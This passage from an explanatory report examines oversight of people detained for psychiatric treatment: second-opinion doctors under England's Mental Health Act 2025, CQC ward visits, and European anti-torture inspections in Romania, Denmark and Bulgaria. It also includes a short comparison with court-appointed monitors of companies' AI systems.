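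The emergency rules will become stricter too. Hospitals will no longer be able to medicate a capable patient against their will just to relieve serious suffering, and they will need a SOAD's certificate to give urgent ECT to a capable patient who refuses it. If exceptional circumstances delay a SOAD's appointment and the patient's life is at risk, the treating clinician can sign instead. The hospital must then tell the regulator, which must publish the number of such cases every year.

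None of these changes applied when the first parts of the Act took effect in December 2025 and February 2026, according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*. The UK government planned to write a new code of practice and train staff first, with the first major reforms tentatively due in 2027/28, according to its *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper*. It expected the whole programme to take about ten years, partly because England and Wales need more SOADs. Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025* reports no definite dates for the remaining changes.

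The delay is frustrating for patients, but starting without enough doctors would also be risky. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* already reported a shortage. A 16-day average wait is tolerable if a hospital requests the certificate well before the third month ends. If the hospital needs the certificate before the first dose, the same wait leaves a very ill person without treatment or tempts the hospital to call the case an emergency. The Act allows SOADs to assess patients by telephone or video. This will save travelling time, but a SOAD on a video call may miss a tremor or a member of staff standing nearby.

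The move from three months to two could also show whether psychiatrists improve their plans because they expect a review. If they tend to reduce doses or stop unnecessary drugs shortly before the SOAD comes, they should start doing so about a month earlier. Hospitals' prescribing records would show this, provided that someone also collects the records from before the change.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

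A SOAD reviews treatment that the treating psychiatrist has proposed and no court has ordered. Without the SOAD, nobody independent would have to consider whether the treatment was right. An order to change an AI system, by contrast, usually comes from a judge who has heard both sides, or from a regulator whose decision the company can challenge in court, so another review of its merits would often repeat that work. Such a review would be most useful later, if a monitor found that the ordered change was failing or doing harm.

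The two cases also differ in who undergoes the change. Wooder had to live with the drugs' side effects, so his refusal deserved weight even if his doctors were right about his illness. When a court makes Meta change an algorithm, the company may lose money, but no one is medicated against their will, and the company has lawyers to argue its case. The people the order protects, such as tenants or teenagers, usually have no right to be consulted by the monitor, whereas a SOAD must see the patient in private.

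This also affects who suffers if the reviewer is slow. Outside emergencies, requiring a certificate before treatment protects a patient from an unwanted drug. But if xAI had needed an expert's approval to tighten Grok's filters, more people would have been left exposed to fake nude images. Advance review makes more sense when a company wants to remove a safeguard, as in New Mexico, where Meta needs permission to weaken its Teen Accounts.

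Second-opinion doctors rarely have to ask whether the hospital is describing the treatment truthfully. Their certificates do not prove that the ward gives only the listed drugs, but the Care Quality Commission partly checks this by visiting wards. By contrast, most of an AI monitor's work is establishing what the company has done.

A monitor with enough access to an AI system can judge a change's effects by running two versions of the model on identical requests and comparing the results. A SOAD cannot observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time, so Feggetter had to predict how Wooder would behave without medication. But a monitor's leniency is harder to judge than a SOAD's. The regulator can look for patterns in nearly 11,000 SOAD decisions a year, while RealPage will have one monitor who reports once a year, and there may be no similar case to compare the findings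 with.

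## Inspection visits to places where people are held and treated

A second-opinion doctor decides on one patient's treatment and may never discover that staff on the same ward lock people in a bare room whenever the ward is short of nurses. Inspectors who examine the whole institution are more likely to find out. They often arrive without warning, talk to patients in private, read the records and recommend changes to the hospital or the government, but they usually cannot order those changes.

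Two sets of inspectors can visit a psychiatric ward in England. CQC, which also runs the second-opinion scheme, sends reviewers, partly to meet Britain's obligations under a United Nations treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, may send its anti-torture committee, the CPT.

### Who can visit, and what they can see

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a UN treaty, requires each country that joins to have a national preventive mechanism, meaning one or more domestic bodies that visit places of detention. Article 4 covers any place where the authorities hold people or knowingly let others hold them, which can include a private care home with locked doors (FCDO, 2006).

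The Protocol requires governments to fund these bodies and guarantee their independence. The bodies choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and nobody may punish a person for talking to them. The Protocol does not expressly mention unannounced visits, but the UN subcommittee that oversees it expects national bodies to be able to make them. In Britain, 21 organisations, including CQC, share this work.

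The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has to notify a government before visiting its country, but can then go to places it has not named in advance. It also records obstruction. For example, after its 2019 visit to Denmark, it called the cooperation excellent but noted a short delay in getting into one Copenhagen police station.

| | National bodies under the Protocol | CPT | CQC's ward visits |
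|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any place of detention, private interviews, information on treatment and conditions | Much the same | Wards, records and private interviews with detained patients |
| Frequency | Regular, with no fixed interval | 22 visits to countries in 2025 | At most two years apart |
| Publication | The government must publish the body's annual report | Confidential unless the government agrees to publish | CQC may publish its findings and reports to Parliament every year |
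| Response | The authorities must consider recommendations and discuss them | The CPT asks the government for a written reply, normally within six months | CQC requests action and can make a hospital publish its plans |

CQC has the most leverage of the three because it also regulates the hospitals. Its guidance for NHS trusts, *Mental Health Act 1983*, states that concerns from a visit may lead to a further inspection. Under section 120B of the Act itself, CQC can also direct a hospital's managers to publish a statement of what they propose to do.

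### Reconstructing the days nobody saw

Reviewers who spend one day on a ward every two years have to learn from patients and records what happened on the other 729. Suppose a patient says that four nurses held her down and injected her one Sunday night. The reviewers can compare her account with the medication chart, the restraint register and the staff rota. If the chart shows an injection but the register shows no restraint, they can ask the manager to explain the discrepancy.

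Private interviews make it easier for patients to raise such incidents, but staff may guess who complained if the reviewers talk to only one person. Interviewing many patients makes it harder to guess. In 2024/25 CQC reviewers interviewed 2,771 patients in private and spoke less formally with another 871. They made 635 visits and requested 3,248 actions, about five per visit.

Most of the visits were unannounced. This makes the evidence more reliable, because a manager with a week's notice can bring in extra nurses, end somebody's seclusion early and fill in missing forms.

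Visits can also show that the people who are supposed to follow a rule do not know about it. An anti-racism framework is mandatory for NHS mental health services in England. When reviewers asked about it on 103 visits in early 2025, staff in 77 per cent of services had not heard of it.

The Care Quality Commission now visits much less often than it did. Its *Monitoring the Mental Health Act 2014/15* (2015) reported 1,292 visits. The total had fallen to 823 by 2023/24, according to Mills & Reeve's *Key insights from CQC’s Monitoring the Mental Health Act* (2025). In 2024/25 it was about half the 2014/15 figure. The CPT's work, by contrast, has grown. Its *35th General Report* (2026) counts 208 days of visits in 2025. Four of that year's 22 visits depended on additional money from member states, so the governments that the CPT inspects also influence how often it can visit.

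### From a visit to a follow-up in Romania

In September 2022 the CPT visited psychiatric hospitals in Romania and told the government about serious failings in forensic hospitals, which hold people the courts have sent for psychiatric treatment, usually after an offence. The Council of Europe's *Romania* reports that the CPT returned in 2024 to check for changes and found that the failings persisted.

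The hospitals had too few staff for large numbers of often agitated patients, and the CPT thought this encouraged staff to isolate patients, restrain them physically or subdue them with drugs. Telling nurses to use less restraint would probably achieve little unless the hospitals also hired more of them or held fewer patients. At Pădureni-Grajduri Hospital, which the CPT visited in both years, work on a planned accommodation block had not begun, and at least 78 of the 409 patients had to share a bed.

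The CPT also found from post-mortem examinations that eight patients in three of the four hospitals had choked to death on food in the previous three years. In its reply, the government described the measures each hospital was taking to protect patients at risk of choking. It also reported that some hospitals had introduced training and closer supervision to prevent staff violence. It pointed to national plans for broader reforms, including mental health care outside hospitals.

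The report appeared in October 2025, three years after the original visit. On its next visit, the CPT can check the specific promises made in the reply. A hospital can introduce a choking assessment fairly quickly, but relieving overcrowding takes money and buildings, so the CPT will need to assess the two separately.

### Denmark's restraint belts

Danish psychiatric hospitals sometimes strap patients to a bed with belts, a practice called fixation. According to the Council of Europe, its anti-torture committee (CPT) went to Denmark in 2019 mainly to review what the authorities had done since the committee's 2014 recommendations. The visit included a secure psychiatric department.

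The European Court of Human Rights also ruled on this practice in *Case of Aggerholm v. Denmark*. A hospital had strapped down a man with paranoid schizophrenia for almost 23 hours. The Danish courts had explained why staff restrained him to protect others, but not why the restraint had to last so long. The European court found the treatment inhuman and degrading. Unlike the CPT, it can issue binding judgments, but only when somebody brings a case.

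The Council of Europe reported that when the CPT returned in 2024, it praised the staff and noted efforts to prevent restraint, but the frequency and duration of fixation remained a major concern. The Danish Government (2025) published a 100-page reply the following June. Denmark also adopted a ten-year plan for psychiatry in 2025, which aims to reduce coercive measures by 30 per cent by 2030.

DIGNITY, the Danish Institute Against Torture (2026), fears that hospitals will partly replace belts with sedating drugs. Suppose a hospital straps patients down 100 times a year and sedates them by force 50 times. If the first figure falls to 60 and the second rises to 90, the total stays at 150, but a target that counted only belts would show a 40 per cent improvement. Inspectors therefore need figures for every kind of coercion, including how long each episode lasted.

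Repeated visits kept belt restraint in Danish hospitals on the government's agenda but did not end the problem. Nobody knows how often the hospitals would have used belts without the visits.

### When a government does not act

The CPT cannot fine a government. Its main sanction is a public statement, which it can issue if a state refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions as the CPT recommends. It issued one about Bulgarian psychiatric hospitals and care homes in 2021. When it returned in March 2023, it found that staff were still hitting psychiatric patients and the use of restraint still fell below international standards, according to the Bulgarian Helsinki Committee's *The mistreatment of psychiatric patients continues* (2024). It did see some progress in the care homes.

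The CPT also complains that some governments respond to findings of police violence by citing the laws against it, as if those laws ruled out abuse. Inspectors who have met an injured prisoner need to know what the police will do differently.

Publication adds pressure because journalists, courts and campaign groups can compare the findings with the government's reply. By February 2026, 20 countries, including the United Kingdom, had agreed to automatic publication of CPT reports. Denmark had switched to this procedure by 2024, and the CPT's report on the country came out about six months after the visit, compared with nine months in 2019–20.

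### Sixteen countries over thirty years

The broadest test of whether monitoring reduces abuse is Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's 2016 study of 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which promotes monitoring, commissioned it. Carver and Handley wrote on the International Law Observer blog that they rejected existing measures of torture because these too often showed changes that had not happened. They built their own score based on how frequent, widespread and severe torture was, and checked human rights reports against other documents and interviews.

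They also scored each country's preventive measures against international standards. The four groups of measures were safeguards in detention, prosecution of torturers, monitoring, and complaints. Each group had separate scores for law and practice. For example, a country's law might entitle suspects to a lawyer, but its police might never let the lawyer in before questioning.

Detention practice had the strongest link with less torture. APT's *Does torture prevention work?* lists prompt access to a lawyer and telling the family about an arrest among the most effective measures. Another article by the same authors, in the International Law Observer, says that prosecution and monitoring also helped, but less. They found that complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect.

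That last result is plausible if officials seldom expect a complaint to have consequences. CQC received 2,552 complaints in 2024/25 and investigated only eight, mainly because it first refers people to the hospital's own procedure. It upheld seven of the eight at least partly. Complaints can therefore help individuals without doing much to deter abuse.

The study is good evidence that monitoring can help, but weaker evidence for the Protocol itself. The APT acknowledges that only two of the countries had a working national mechanism during part of the period. The score also left out ill-treatment short of torture, which probably includes much of the overuse of restraint on psychiatric wards.

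### Why it is hard to credit the visits

Torture fell in all 16 countries. Anything that increased over the same three decades, such as mobile phone ownership, would therefore correlate with less torture unless the analysis removed the common trend. Political change causes a similar problem. A new government might admit inspectors, prosecute violent officers and let lawyers into police stations in the same year, and a researcher could not easily separate the effects.

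The measures may also depend on one another. For example, a lawyer who sees an injured client can alert the monitors, and monitors can check whether the police let lawyers in. Petersen points out in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that Carver and Handley did not analyse these relationships. If monitoring works partly by improving detention practice, a comparison that treats the two as competing explanations will underestimate the effect of monitoring.

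Monitoring also changes how much abuse outsiders hear about. Suppose police torture 1,000 people a year and 100 cases become known. After inspectors arrive, the true number falls to 600, but 240 cases become known. The reported total has more than doubled, although torture has fallen by 40 per cent. Carver and Handley's cross-checking reduces the risk of mistaking better reporting for more torture, but cannot remove it.

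The English figures are just as easy to misread. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, CQC made fewer visits, while hospitals reported more restraint and other restrictive interventions. The rate among patients under 18 has more than doubled in two years. Fewer visits might have contributed to the increase, but CQC also found that patients were more unwell when they arrived and that wards were short of experienced staff. Some hospitals may also have become better at reporting.

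CQC could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which wards to visit early in each two-year cycle and comparing their later use of restraint with that of wards not yet visited. It would still immediately visit any ward where it had serious concerns, and would leave those wards out of the comparison. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors also used random assignment. Reviewers would have to check the restraint records in both groups, since a visit might improve the recording rather than the care.

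Counting the recommendations that hospitals carry out would be a poor measure, as it was at Upstart, because a hospital could put up nine recommended notices and still not hire the nurses it needs. A more useful record would show whether the hospital had carried out each important recommendation by the next visit, and what had happened to patients in the meantime.

### Can inspection make a bad institution respectable?

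Some critics argue that visits help governments defend institutions that ought to close. A minister can point to the inspections as proof of oversight, and a hospital can quote the favorable parts of a report. The CPT's account of Denmark, for example, warmly praises Aarhus University Hospital as well as criticizing fixation. Inspectors may also come to accept what they see every year. The foreword to the Care Quality Commission's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2022/23* (2024) called many of the report's issues "all too familiar".

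The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to abolish forced psychiatric treatment, whereas the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture accepts it under strict safeguards. An inspector who recommends a better procedure for forced injections may improve patients' lives, but from the UN committee's point of view, the recommendation also helps preserve a practice that should end.

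Defenders of visits reply that people on the wards need protection now, whatever happens to the institutions later. Inspectors can also support alternatives to institutions, as the CPT has done by urging Romania to move towards care in the community. In its report on the Romanian hospitals, the CPT concluded that the treatment of some patients could amount to inhuman and degrading treatment, so the report did not make the hospitals look respectable.

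The critics' case is strongest when the findings stay secret. The CPT visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021, but most reports remain confidential, so the government could say it had admitted inspectors without the public learning what they found. Russia withdrew from the convention in 2025. According to the CPT, no independent body from outside the country now monitors its places of detention.
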